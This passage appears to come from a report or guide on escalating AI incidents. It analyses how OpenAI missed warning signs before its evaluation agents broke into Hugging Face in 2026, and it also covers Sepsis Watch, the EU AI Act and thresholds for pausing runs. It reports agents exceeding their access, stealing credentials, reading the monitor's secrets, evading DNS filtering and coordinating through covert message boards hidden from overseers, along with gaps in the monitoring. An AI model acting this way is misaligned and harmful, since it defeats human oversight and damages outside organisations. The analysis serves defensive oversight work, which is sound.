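| What is the current explanation, and why might it be wrong? | Chance, but I saw no such misses in the month before |
| What has nobody checked? | Whether other shifts have had the same problem |
| Who needs to know? | The safety officer and the engineer who handled the upgrade |
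| Have they confirmed it in their own words? | The safety officer has; the engineer has not |

Sharing everything can overwhelm people with information. Full disclosure worked in the emergency task because there were only 11 facts, but one agent's trace can run to millions of tokens. The log should therefore hold short statements with links to the evidence. For example, the sentence "The car moved after the impact and dragged the pedestrian" would have been more useful to the people giving briefings than a folder of over 100 photographs.

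Confidentiality is a more serious problem. Cruise told the contractor to deliver his phone by hand instead of posting his pictures in the usual channel, which he believes was to protect the injured woman's privacy. That was a good reason to restrict the pictures, but he could still have posted a description of what they showed. Sometimes the information itself is sensitive, such as a suspicion about an employee or an unfixed security hole. A few named people from different departments could then read and compare all the restricted entries. The monitored agents should not be able to read the log, because it could show them what their overseers have noticed.

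The hardest objection to answer is that everyone may assume somebody else has read the log, much as reviewers in pairs put in less effort. Suppose six people need a fact, and each independently has a 50% chance of noticing it in a shared channel. The chance that at least one of them notices is

$$1-0.5^6 \approx 98\%,$$

but the chance that all six do is only $0.5^6$, or 1.6%. A busy channel is therefore a good way to make sure that somebody knows and a poor way to make sure that everybody does.

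Read receipts don't solve this. Cruise could tell who had opened its incident database, but not whether they had looked at the photographs. Sending the fact to named people and asking each to repeat it in their own words is more reliable. This takes time, so a team should reserve it for facts that would change what the recipient does. Even if each of the six has a 95% chance of taking in the fact this way, the chance that all six will is only 74%, so somebody has to follow up with anyone who hasn't confirmed.

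People's questions can also reveal what they don't know. City transport, police and fire officials saw Cruise's video without interruptions and discussed the dragging with staff. The mayor's office and the state and federal regulators did not ask directly about the dragging. Cruise's leaders never met to compare the briefings, so they missed this sign that most of the officials might not have understood what happened.

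## What OpenAI's teams saw before the Hugging Face break-in

Cruise's staff had only hours to get the facts to the right people, but some OpenAI staff saw a warning sign more than six weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Others saw further signs after that, but OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until a week after it ended.

### The signals and who saw them

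Most of the events below involve ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and the message board that agents had improvised on OpenAI's package server since May. The table mainly follows OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | Signal | Who saw it | How they classed it | What they did | Who did not learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | Not published | Not published | Incident-response leaders, who still did not know of the board in early July |
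| 27 June | Alert about agents scanning the research network, traced to an ExploitGym run and the message board | On-call responders | No need to stop the run | Let it continue | The same leaders, as regards the board |
| 4–5 July | Outage of the package server, then an alert | Incident responders | Serious compromise of the server | Took it offline, rebuilt it and withdrew the agents' credentials | Leaders knew of the compromise but not of the board |
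| 7 July | None | – | Problem fixed | Resumed the evaluations | Leaders still did not know of the board |
| 11–13 July | The intrusion | Nobody at OpenAI | – | Nothing | All of OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in | Anyone who read the announcement | Attack by an unknown party | OpenAI got in touch the next day | Neither company knew who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks whether the break-in affected its data | Staff at both companies | A customer's enquiry | Assessed the effect on OpenAI's data | Neither company saw the connection |
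| 19 July | Alert about unusual use of accounts on the package server | Incident responders | Agents misbehaving in ExploitGym, unrelated to Hugging Face | Began stopping the runs | Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Both companies find the same credentials in their evidence | Investigators at both companies | Probably one incident | OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely | The public, until 21 July |

OpenAI believed on 7 July that the problem was fixed, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), an account of a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

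OpenAI missed a chance to make the connection earlier in its enquiry on 17 July. It asked whether its own data was safe, as any customer would, but not whether any of its systems appeared in the evidence. If Hugging Face's investigators had already found the address of OpenAI's package server, OpenAI could have learned of it by asking the second question. That might have saved three days, and the agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure on the second of those days.

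### What the leaders knew in early July

According to OpenAI's report, when the company repaired the server on 5 and 6 July, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

This sentence covers only leaders. The responders who investigated the alert on 27 June had already found the message board, at least eight days before the repair. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post OpenAI published with the report, narrows the statement to the leaders responsible for the 5 July incident. On that wording, leaders elsewhere in the company could have known.

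OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote on X in August that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". He added that the investigators' theory that day was wildly different from what OpenAI knows now. Stuckey was well placed to know this, but he also has an obvious interest in saying it.

The way OpenAI repaired the server is better evidence that its leaders did not know about the message board. According to the blog post, rebuilding the server cleared the board as a side effect. If leaders had known about the board, they would probably have removed it deliberately and checked whether agents could start another. The agents started another on 8 July, one day after the evaluations resumed.

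According to the technical report published on 26 August, some staff noticed the messages about 40 days before the repair, and the leaders still had not understood the problem when the repair was finished. Press accounts from early August had given a different impression. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI discovered the messages in early July and shut the operation down, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that staff had failed to notice them for weeks.

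OpenAI could probably have found out on 5 July that the agents were addressing requests to each other. Responders discovered unauthorised storage areas on the server that day, and OpenAI kept a copy of everything on it. Anyone who read the agents' files would have seen the requests. The sentence about the leaders is therefore probably true, but it doesn't explain why they lacked information that their own responders had.

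### Whether the signal was missing

One possible explanation is that OpenAI's systems never produced a signal for anyone to read. This fits the intrusion itself, since OpenAI's automated monitors, which read a model's reasoning text, did not run on the evaluations in this incident. The technical report lists no alert between 5 and 19 July, when the agents got back onto the internet, set up their new message board and broke into another company. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, faults the monitoring for not alerting the researchers who ran the evaluation.

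Even a crude measure could have helped. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board, so a given unsolved task was

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved. Agents that spent more effort reasoning were also more likely to use the board. A dashboard that listed the longest runs on unsolved tasks would have pointed a reviewer to roughly the right place. That is easy to see afterwards, but a team can tell in advance that an agent stuck on an impossible task for a long time is worth a look.

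Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the incident to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times article. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees are anonymous, but the Times saw the messages. OpenAI responded that it takes security concerns seriously and recognises a need to move faster. If the account is right, the gap in monitoring was partly the result of the executives' decision to put the release schedule first.

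OpenAI may also have missed an earlier sign. The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found evidence in September that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were looking for ways in, though they saw no sign that this attempt succeeded. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event, but the researchers said the activity went beyond what OpenAI had described.

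Wiedermann-Moeller argues that catching this in May could have prevented the July attack. That is possible, but OpenAI's staff did catch something in late May and again in June, and a missing signal can't explain why the attack still happened after those catches.

### Whether staff misjudged it

On 27 June the alert reached the right people. On-call responders investigated it, traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop. OpenAI does not explain why. One plausible reason is that scanning a network looks normal in a test of hacking skills, so an alert about it is weak evidence that anything is wrong.

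The message board was much stronger evidence, because nothing in the test called for it and OpenAI had not meant these agents to communicate at all. The agents had also gained administrator rights on the package server the evening before. The report mentions responders finding an unauthorised account there only on 5 July, so they probably overlooked it in June.

The threshold rule for alerts applies to this decision too. If a break-in does 100 times as much harm as a needless stop, and stopping would prevent it, stopping is worthwhile once the chance of a break-in is above about 1%. An unexplained channel between agents that were practising attacks seems to put the chance above that level. But OpenAI does not report how many similar alerts its responders had correctly let pass, so it is hard to tell whether the decision was careless or followed a reasonable policy that failed once.

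The judgement on 5 July was more understandable but had worse consequences. Responders recognised a serious compromise and treated it as a security flaw in the package server. They revoked credentials, blocked the vulnerable routes and told the software's maker. This is a good response to an ordinary intruder, who then has to find another way in. But two days later OpenAI put these agents back inside and gave them the same kind of task. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, they had reached the internet again.

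Rebuilding the server also left the model unchanged. OpenAI notes that the agents behind the new message board ran on a model it had trained while the old board existed. It later found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during one of that model's training runs. Someone who saw the incident as a problem with the agents' behaviour might have asked what the model had learned and whether closing one route was enough.

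### Whether they failed to pass it on

The late-May observation is the hardest to assess because OpenAI has published little about it. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet. The technical report attributes this knowledge only to "an internal team". OpenAI has not disclosed which team it was, or whether the team told anyone or tried to stop the activity.

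The leaders' ignorance in July suggests that the observation never reached them, and that the findings of 27 June either did not reach them or reached them without any mention of the message board. When a reporter asked why the staff who knew had not told security leaders, an OpenAI spokesperson did not explain, and repeated that, with the benefit of hindsight, the company could have responded earlier.

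A likely reason is that the behaviour of agents does not always fit OpenAI's traditional categories of safety and security incidents, as the company says in its plans for reform. A researcher who sees an agent leave a note on a server may take it for a curious side effect of training, while a security responder who sees the same server under attack may take the attack for a software flaw. Neither has an obvious reason to call the other, so nobody combines what they know, much as in a hidden profile.

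The May observation could have changed the decision on 27 June. The message board alone might have looked like a quirk of one test. A responder who knew that another team had seen the same thing a month earlier would have realised that it had persisted and that agents had already used forbidden internet access in the same period.

Leaders might not have acted on the warning even if it had been passed on to them. The two employees who worried about monitoring said they had raised their concerns with top executives and nothing changed. Leaders also allowed the evaluations to resume within two days of a compromise they knew was serious. But the warning would have given them a good reason to look for other places where agents could leave messages.

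These explanations cover different dates, and OpenAI lost more time to the earlier failures. The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, about 46 days after the late-May observation, 14 days after the June alert and six days after responders opened the July incident. Better monitoring of the resumed evaluations could have gained three or four days at most. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) sums up the report as a case of warning signs that OpenAI both missed and failed to act on. The failure to act seems more important. In its blog post, OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it "responded to and escalated early warning signs" contributed to the incident.

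### Would today's monitoring have caught it sooner?

OpenAI says that if its current monitoring system had been running at the time, it "would have caught the initial relevant activity" and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company does not say which activity it means or which moment it counts as the breach, but its timeline allows a rough check of the main candidates.

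| Event, with time in UTC | Before Hugging Face's servers first gave up confidential data (11 July, 04:38) | Before agents first ran commands there (11 July, 16:07) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet again (8 July, 00:06) | 77 hours | 88 hours |
| Agents start a new message board (8 July, 16:01) | 61 hours | 72 hours |
| Agents run code in a system hosted by the company Modal (9 July, 08:30) | 44 hours | 56 hours |
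| Agents share 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials (10 July, 09:41) | 19 hours | 30 hours |

A page about any of the first three events would have given more than a day's warning under either definition, but a page about the credentials would have done so only under the later one. The claim's timing is therefore plausible, if slightly conservative.

A day should also have been enough time to act. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours after the alert. That was too late to protect OpenAI's own systems, because agents had already read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. But the same response time would have been short enough to stop the attack on Hugging Face if responders had been paged on 8 or 9 July.

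It is less certain that the monitor would have sent that page. For its review of past runs, OpenAI used what it had learned from the investigation to improve the monitor's recall (the share of bad events it catches) for the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. If the system now in use includes those improvements, the claim is only that a detector catches the case its developers tuned it on. But a monitor would not need much tuning to notice what the agents wrote, because their reasoning text was remarkably frank. One noted that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and that this was arguably unauthorised.

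The problem of false alarms is harder to dismiss. ExploitGym's tasks require agents to exploit software, so their reasoning is full of attacks even when they behave. Suppose a team runs all 898 tasks ten times, and the monitor wrongly pages somebody for 1% of the 8,980 runs. That would produce about 90 false pages, which would take about 45 hours to review at half an hour each. A real page could easily arrive after dozens of false ones. OpenAI has not published how many pages its monitor would have sent during the same week about agents that were doing nothing wrong.

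OpenAI says its monitors already covered many of its main training runs before the incident, but it has not said whether they covered the runs in May during which the message board first appeared. If they did, either the monitors missed the board or nobody acted on their alerts. If they did not, the case for wider coverage is stronger.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. That fixes the July gap, and new paging rules should make alerts harder to ignore. But an alert doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop a run. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, responders investigated a signal, found the message board and let the run continue. OpenAI claims that its current system would have paged someone, which is likely, but it does not claim that this person would have stopped the agents, and the company's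 history gives reason to doubt it.

A safeguard depends less on people if it can block an action without waiting for anyone to answer a page. OpenAI's coding product has an optional mode in which another model reviews risky tool calls before they run and can block them. In preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for it either.

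### The German wiki

In September, outside researchers reported that thousands of OpenAI agents had been using DseWiki, an old German-language website about programming, as a message board. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI admits to 'wiki incident' after its agents were discovered* (2026) reports that the agents wrote some 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names in May and June, sharing information that would help them with their tests. On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged the incident, which it had known about but not disclosed.

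The wiki's moderators saw the activity at the time and began deleting pages. According to Willison, the agents noticed the deletions on 19 June and started making backup copies, their activity fell to zero on 22 June, and a last burst of edits followed on 1 and 2 July. The moderators had clear evidence of a problem, but they were not part of OpenAI's oversight and may not have known whose agents these were.

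It is less clear who at OpenAI knew, and when. The agents stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). The researchers, from the AI safety group Nightingale Collective, inferred from this that employees had probably found out and shut the agents down. The timing supports that inference, but the runs could also have ended on schedule. OpenAI's records of who stopped which run, and why, could settle the question.

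If the researchers are right, someone at OpenAI had discovered by 22 June that agents were using a website as a message board, and considered it serious enough to stop them. Five days later, on-call responders found agents using an internal server the same way and let them continue. This would be strong evidence that the company failed to pass on what it knew. The July edits would also suggest that whoever intervened stopped particular runs without making sure other agents could not reach the site.

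The independent investigation also did not cover the episode. Wijk and colleagues examined 26 June to 13 July and focused on the agents' behaviour, so their report could not establish who had seen the earlier signs. Fortune writes that OpenAI's silence about the wiki has revived questions about its handling of the Hugging Face breach. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders made them public. The outsiders had no access to OpenAI's logs and worked from what the agents had left on other people's websites.

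OpenAI's two documents of 26 August differ on how much blame the company accepts. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the blog post says they "should have". In September the company promised a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, and a spokesperson said it was still reviewing how it responds to this kind of incident. OpenAI could most usefully publish an account of what the internal team saw in late May, whom it told, and what they decided to do.

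## Deciding who is told and who may stop the system

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call responders saw the agents' message board and let the run continue, while the leaders of incident response did not know about it. The people watching an AI system are often not the people who can change what it does. An escalation procedure connects the two groups, and it should set out in advance who is told about a problem, how soon, and who has decision rights, meaning the stated authority to pause, stop or restart the system.

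### Nurses who watch and physicians who decide

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina deliberately separated receiving alerts from deciding on treatment. In November 2018 it launched Sepsis Watch, a model that estimates every hour how likely each emergency patient is to develop sepsis. A nurse from the rapid response team, which helps with deteriorating patients throughout the hospital, follows the results on a tablet. A black card means that a patient already meets the criteria for sepsis, and a red card means a high risk of it. For both, the nurse reads the patient's chart and calls the emergency physician in charge, who alone can decide to treat. The nurse then tracks whether the staff complete the treatment on time.

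*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, by Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, reports that an earlier alert system at Duke had worn out front-line staff without improving outcomes. The new system's designers therefore sent alerts to people who had time to read them, and agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. On an average day, about 14 patients met the sepsis criteria and another seven were at high risk, together fewer than one an hour.

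Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven physicians. The physicians admitted that they were more likely to ignore pop-up alerts in the patient record, whereas a phone call got their attention at once. To make the calls welcome, the nurses grouped patients from the same part of the department, avoided the minutes before a shift change, and mentioned something from the chart to show that they had read it. Hao (2023), in *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*, writes that the nurses saved everything for one call a day. That would be odd for a disease whose first treatments are due within three hours, and the nurses themselves described grouping patients, not waiting all day.

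Duke also shortened the route for messages. At first the rapid response nurse called a charge nurse, who managed incoming patients and was supposed to pass the message to the bedside nurse. Within months the team had the rapid response nurse call the bedside nurse directly and began using a feature of the patient record that shows which physician is covering each patient. Both changes are easy to make, and an AI company could copy them by listing, next to every agent run, the person currently available to stop it.

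### What the arrangement cost the nurses

The nurses had the information but not the authority. Hao reports that one nurse thought "Are you kidding me?" on hearing that nurses would be calling senior physicians about diagnoses. The two groups worked in different parts of the hospital and mostly didn't know each other. The new tool had disrupted the usual hierarchy, and the nurses smoothed things over with tact and emotional effort that the institution tended not to see or value. Elish and Watkins call this repair work in *Repairing Innovation*.

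Physicians asked the nurses why the model had flagged somebody who looked well, and the nurses couldn't answer because the model gives no reasons. Some physicians were busy resuscitating another patient, and one nurse described waiting an hour or two to reach them, which could use up most of the three hours. Nurses also sometimes waited for more test results before they felt confident enough to call.

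The nurses also deferred to physicians. One told Sandhu and colleagues that there was no point arguing with a physician who wasn't worried, since the physician knew the patient and the nurse had only a screen. This is usually sensible, and *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) lists respect for professional discretion among the values behind the project. But deferring means the nurse's judgement counts only when the physician already partly agrees. A nurse who still disagrees after the call needs someone else to turn to, such as a second physician on duty for this purpose. Duke University instead considered letting the nurses order treatment for suitable patients themselves, in a second phase described in *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, the record of its clinical trial.

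### Whether Sepsis Watch worked

It is unclear how much the system helped. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which built it, claims that the share of patients who got the required treatment within three hours doubled after the launch. But in the hospital's figures for March to August 2018, 51% of 1,377 emergency patients with sepsis already received antibiotics and the two main tests within three hours, a share too high to double. The claim refers to figures Duke reports to the government, which presumably started from a lower base. Hao mentions a dramatic fall in deaths but describes the evidence as anecdotal.

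The trial enrolled 32,003 patients in a single group, so Duke can compare them only with earlier patients, and care may have improved for other reasons. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, found that the model predicts well at four sites of another health system, with an AUROC between 0.906 and 0.960. They tested the predictions on past records, so the result doesn't show that the telephone calls would work there too.

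A different sepsis model provides better evidence on whether telling someone helps. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that the model's introduction in two emergency departments coincided with a fall of 1.9 percentage points in deaths from sepsis. Patients got antibiotics sooner in the roughly 55% of cases where nurses reported passing the concern on. Nurses may have passed it on more readily when a patient was plainly ill, and a physician would have treated those patients quickly anyway. The result still suggests that it matters whether nurses pass the concern on, and in almost half the cases they either didn't or there was no record that they had.

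### Blame without control

Elish, an anthropologist, had earlier coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a risk to people in the nurses' position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the organisation that runs it.

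Suppose a nurse calls about a red card, the physician isn't worried, and the patient dies. The log records a correct warning and a nurse who moved on to the next patient, but it may not record that the nurse had no power to order antibiotics. Some physicians saw a similar danger for themselves, and asked in the early months whether they could be sued for malpractice if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis.

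The operator in the Tempe crash is a harder case. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. She could have watched the road, so she had more control than the term suggests. But Uber had chosen to have her work alone, with the car's own emergency braking disabled.

A manager can find overseers who lack the power to fulfil their duties by listing each overseer's duties beside her powers. If someone must "ensure" that an agent behaves but needs a colleague's permission to stop it, the log should record whether the colleague gave permission. An entry such as "02:40, responder recommended a stop; 02:55, research manager declined" takes seconds to write. It makes clear that the person who made the decision is responsible for it, and probably makes that person think a little longer before deciding.

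### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires some of this for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, medicine and policing. It divides the duties between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it.

| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider | Overseers can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar |
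| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; keep logs for at least six months; suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities if the system may present a risk |

Six months would have been enough for the Hugging Face case, where 69 days passed between the first note on the package server and the discovery, but it may be too short for a slow drift in a medical tool.

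Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement where they consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, the areas where a false match could do the most damage.

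Under this rule either person can block an action, so two people who each independently recognise 80% of false matches let only 4% through. If each also wrongly rejects 5% of true matches, the pair loses

$$1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$$

of those. The 4% depends on the word "separately", as it does for any pair of reviewers.

The Act requires overseers to have authority but sets no deadline for using it. A hospital could name a well-trained safety officer with full power to suspend the head-scan tool and still have nobody available to suspend it at three in the morning. The Act also excludes most research and testing done before a product reaches the market, so these articles would probably not have covered the agents in OpenAI's internal tests.

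None of the four articles binds high-risk systems yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. A main reason the European Commission gave when it proposed the delay in November 2025 was that the technical standards were late. Companies that follow the standards can presume they comply with the law. Without the standards, each company has to work out for itself what effective oversight means.

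### OpenAI's escalation rules, step by step

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 contains unusually concrete rules for agents under training or test. It describes both what the company had already done and what it only intended to do.

| Situation | Rule | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor flags a run | Notify security and research staff within 30 minutes | In force, as a goal |
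| The alert is among the most severe | Page staff at any hour | In force |
| A responder answers the page | The responder may end the experiment | In force |
| The paged teams can't conclusively rule the flag false within 30 minutes | They are expected to pause the activity | In force, as an expectation |
| Nobody answers the page | Software ends the evaluation | In development |
| Responders must stop many runs at once | One tool finds and halts them by agent, task or type | In development |
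| The behaviour is neither a plain safety problem nor a plain security problem | A list of behaviours, graded by severity, fixes the response | In development |
| Someone must isolate systems, warn outsiders or approve a restart | Stated decision rights | Planned |

A CyberScoop article on OpenAI's rules reports that unresolved problems will pause the work automatically. The technical report says only that people are expected to pause it. The automatic pause was still in development, and it covered cases where nobody responds, not cases where somebody responds but can't decide.

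The best part of these rules is that responders in doubt now have half an hour to find a reason to let the run continue, and otherwise they pause it. In June, they needed a reason to stop it. A tired person at night can follow the new rule without having to win an argument with the research team.

The rule could still allow a repeat of the June decision, because "false positive" can mean either an alert about something that did not happen or an alert about something harmless. The alert on 27 June was accurate, since agents were scanning the network, so the rule would have led to a pause under the first meaning. Under the second, the same responders could have called the alert a false positive, because scanning looks normal in a hacking test. The planned list of behaviours should close this gap, because it includes unauthorised coordination between agents. With that list, responders would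 have had to escalate because of the message board, whatever they thought of the scanning.

Speed is a bigger problem, because under these rules half an hour may pass before anyone hears of a flag and another half hour before the teams have to pause. OpenAI's timeline shows that agents can act faster than this. On 26 May they set up a relay on an outside website at 20:49 and were sending a search request through it five minutes later. On 26 June they obtained administrator rights on the package server at 20:15 and had created two administrator accounts by 20:37. In either case, a notice that met the 30-minute goal could have arrived after the agents had taken these steps. In its blog post, the company accepts the general point and calls for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves".

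These rules soon applied to a real case. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past DNS filtering, which blocks access to forbidden internet addresses, and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had also announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, but the Associated Press linked this wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

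The barrier failed, but the company did stop the run, and its response went well beyond that one run. This is a clear change from June. It is weaker evidence that the escalation rules work, because a company that has just been through a public scandal might stop quickly under any rules. Judging the rules would require knowing when a monitor flagged the agent, when a person heard about it and when the run ended.

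### When to pause

How likely does harm have to be before a responder should pause a run? Let $q$ be the probability that the run will cause harm if it continues, $H$ the cost of that harm, $C$ the cost of pausing, and $s$ the share of the harm that a pause would prevent. Letting the run continue costs $qH$ on average. Pausing costs $C$ plus whatever harm it fails to prevent, $q(1-s)H$. Pausing is therefore cheaper when

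$$q > \frac{C}{sH}.$$

If a pause costs $50,000 and would prevent all of a $5 million harm, it is worth its cost when the probability of harm is above 1%. If the pause would come too late to prevent half the damage, that threshold rises to 2%. The rule is similar to the one for alerts, except that the company pays for the pause whether or not the danger was real.

A responder with only two choices will often pick the wrong one, so it helps to have something in between. Suppose that cutting a run's network access costs $5,000, because most of the work can go on, and prevents 80% of the harm. Compared with doing nothing, this is worthwhile once $q$ exceeds

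$$\frac{5{,}000}{0.8 \times 5{,}000{,}000} = 0.125\%.$$

A full pause costs another $45,000 and prevents the remaining 20%, so it is worth adding only above 4.5%. Between the two thresholds, the best response is to cut the network and keep investigating. With these numbers, the 1% rule would have stopped some runs that only needed disconnecting and left others connected when they should have been disconnected.

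The same reasoning applies to the half hour in which OpenAI's responders investigate. If the $50,000 is the cost of pausing the run for a day, a 30-minute pause costs about $1,040. If the danger is spread evenly over the day, the threshold for pausing is still 1%, because the shorter pause prevents proportionally less harm. But an alert usually comes when something is already happening. If a tenth of the danger falls in that first half hour, the threshold drops to about 0.2%. For the most serious alerts, it would therefore be better to pause the run before investigating, provided that it can resume without losing work.

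The formula also suggests that a research team should not decide alone whether to pause a run, because the team bears the whole cost of a pause while much of the harm may fall on others, as it did on Hugging Face. A team that bears only a tenth of the $5 million in harm stands to lose $500,000, so it will wait, reasonably from its own point of view, until the chance of harm is 10%. Both the person whose deadline depends on a run and someone else should be able to stop it.

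Nobody can reliably judge at three in the morning whether a run has a 1% chance of being dangerous, so that estimate has to be built into the triggers beforehand. If one run in 10,000 is dangerous, evidence must be about 101 times as common in dangerous runs as in harmless ones to raise the probability to 1%. An agent using an account that nobody gave it might meet that standard in an ordinary office task but probably wouldn't in a hacking test, so hacking tests need their own list of triggers.

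Companies can commit to larger pauses in the same way. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had halted some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned runs, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its published policy already required it to pause development of any model that reached the "Critical" level of risk, and it had decided that its unreleased model Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. If so, a threshold set in advance helped bring about the pause, although the timing makes it hard to believe the break-in had no influence.

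### The case against frequent stops

If a team pauses runs whenever the chance of harm reaches 1%, 99 out of 100 pauses right at that threshold will be unnecessary. Together, the 100 pauses cost $5 million, as much as the one harm they prevent. The people whose work keeps stopping see the 99 unnecessary pauses but not the harm that was prevented. The formula leaves out how they react. They will press for a higher threshold, move work to systems with weaker monitoring, or stop taking the responders seriously.

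Duke's physicians reacted similarly to much smaller interruptions. One described every call as completely disruptive, and even less helpful when it brought no new information. Duke responded by dropping calls about patients if the physician had already clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment. This removed only the calls that could change nothing, which is a better remedy than making nurses more reluctant to call.

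Stopping a system can also do harm. If the hospital suspends its head-scan tool, urgent scans no longer move to the front of the queue. Halting an agent halfway through moving a database may leave the database in a worse state than finishing the move or never starting it. The equivalent in medicine is overtreatment, which Sendak and colleagues planned to measure at Duke because early antibiotics don't help every patient the model flags. $C$ should include these harms, and a team that counts only lost working hours will set its threshold too low.

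When a company tests a model for dangerous abilities such as hacking, it learns less about a model it may later release if responders end the test whenever the agent does something alarming. That is a good reason to run such tests with no route to anyone else's systems, so that responders rarely need to stop them. Once an agent has found a route out, the argument for letting the test continue is weak, because the company has already learned the main thing it ran the test to find out.

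Even a long series of needless pauses is weak evidence that a team is too cautious. If the true chance of harm at each pause is 1%, the chance that a hundred pauses in a row prevent nothing is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%.$$

A manager who raised the threshold after such a year would often be reacting to luck. The team learns more by recording what each pause cost and what the responder had seen. Every pause provides data on costs, so the team can get a good estimate of $C$ within months. It may never see enough disasters to estimate $H$ or $q$, so it has to debate those values openly.

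### How long a stop takes

In March 2026, an internal AI agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it, according to Srikumar and Nguyen. Someone still had to act after that. The time to containment is the sum of four delays:

$$T = t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{notify}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}}.$$

The two hours at Meta are the first of these periods. OpenAI's rules limit the next two periods to about half an hour each, and its planned shutdown tool should shorten the last. None of the rules would have helped during Meta's two hours, because every time limit in them starts when a monitor flags something.

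In July, OpenAI's responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours after an alert. If a monitor had flagged the activity at once and everyone had used all the time allowed under the August rules, the delay would have been about an hour, long enough for an agent that acts every ten seconds to take about 360 actions.

Halving the response time roughly halves the harm when the harm builds up steadily, as when data sits on a page that a few more employees open every hour. But if an agent copies a password in the first minute, responding in one hour is no better than responding in two, and only an automatic block could have prevented the harm. A team should therefore work on speeding up human response where harm builds up slowly, and on automatic blocks where it happens at once.

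### Writing down who may do what

For the invented hospital, where an agent restarted a service with an administrator's password, the decision rights could fit on one page.

| Action | Who may take it alone | Who must hear at once | Who may reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one agent run | Any overseer, or the monitor | The person who started the run | The on-call responder |
| Withdraw an agent's account or network access | The on-call responder | The security team and the person who started the run | The head of security |
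| Suspend the head-scan tool | The safety officer, or the senior radiologist on duty | Every radiologist on shift, because the queue changes | The safety officer and a senior radiologist together |
| Warn another organisation that it may be affected | The head of security or the compliance officer | Management | Nobody |

In every row, stopping a run is easier than restarting it. One person can pause a run on a suspicion, but whoever lets it continue should write down what was wrong, what has changed, and what would show that the problem is back. When OpenAI resumed its evaluations on 7 July, an accurate record of what had changed would have listed repairs to the server but no changes to the agents.

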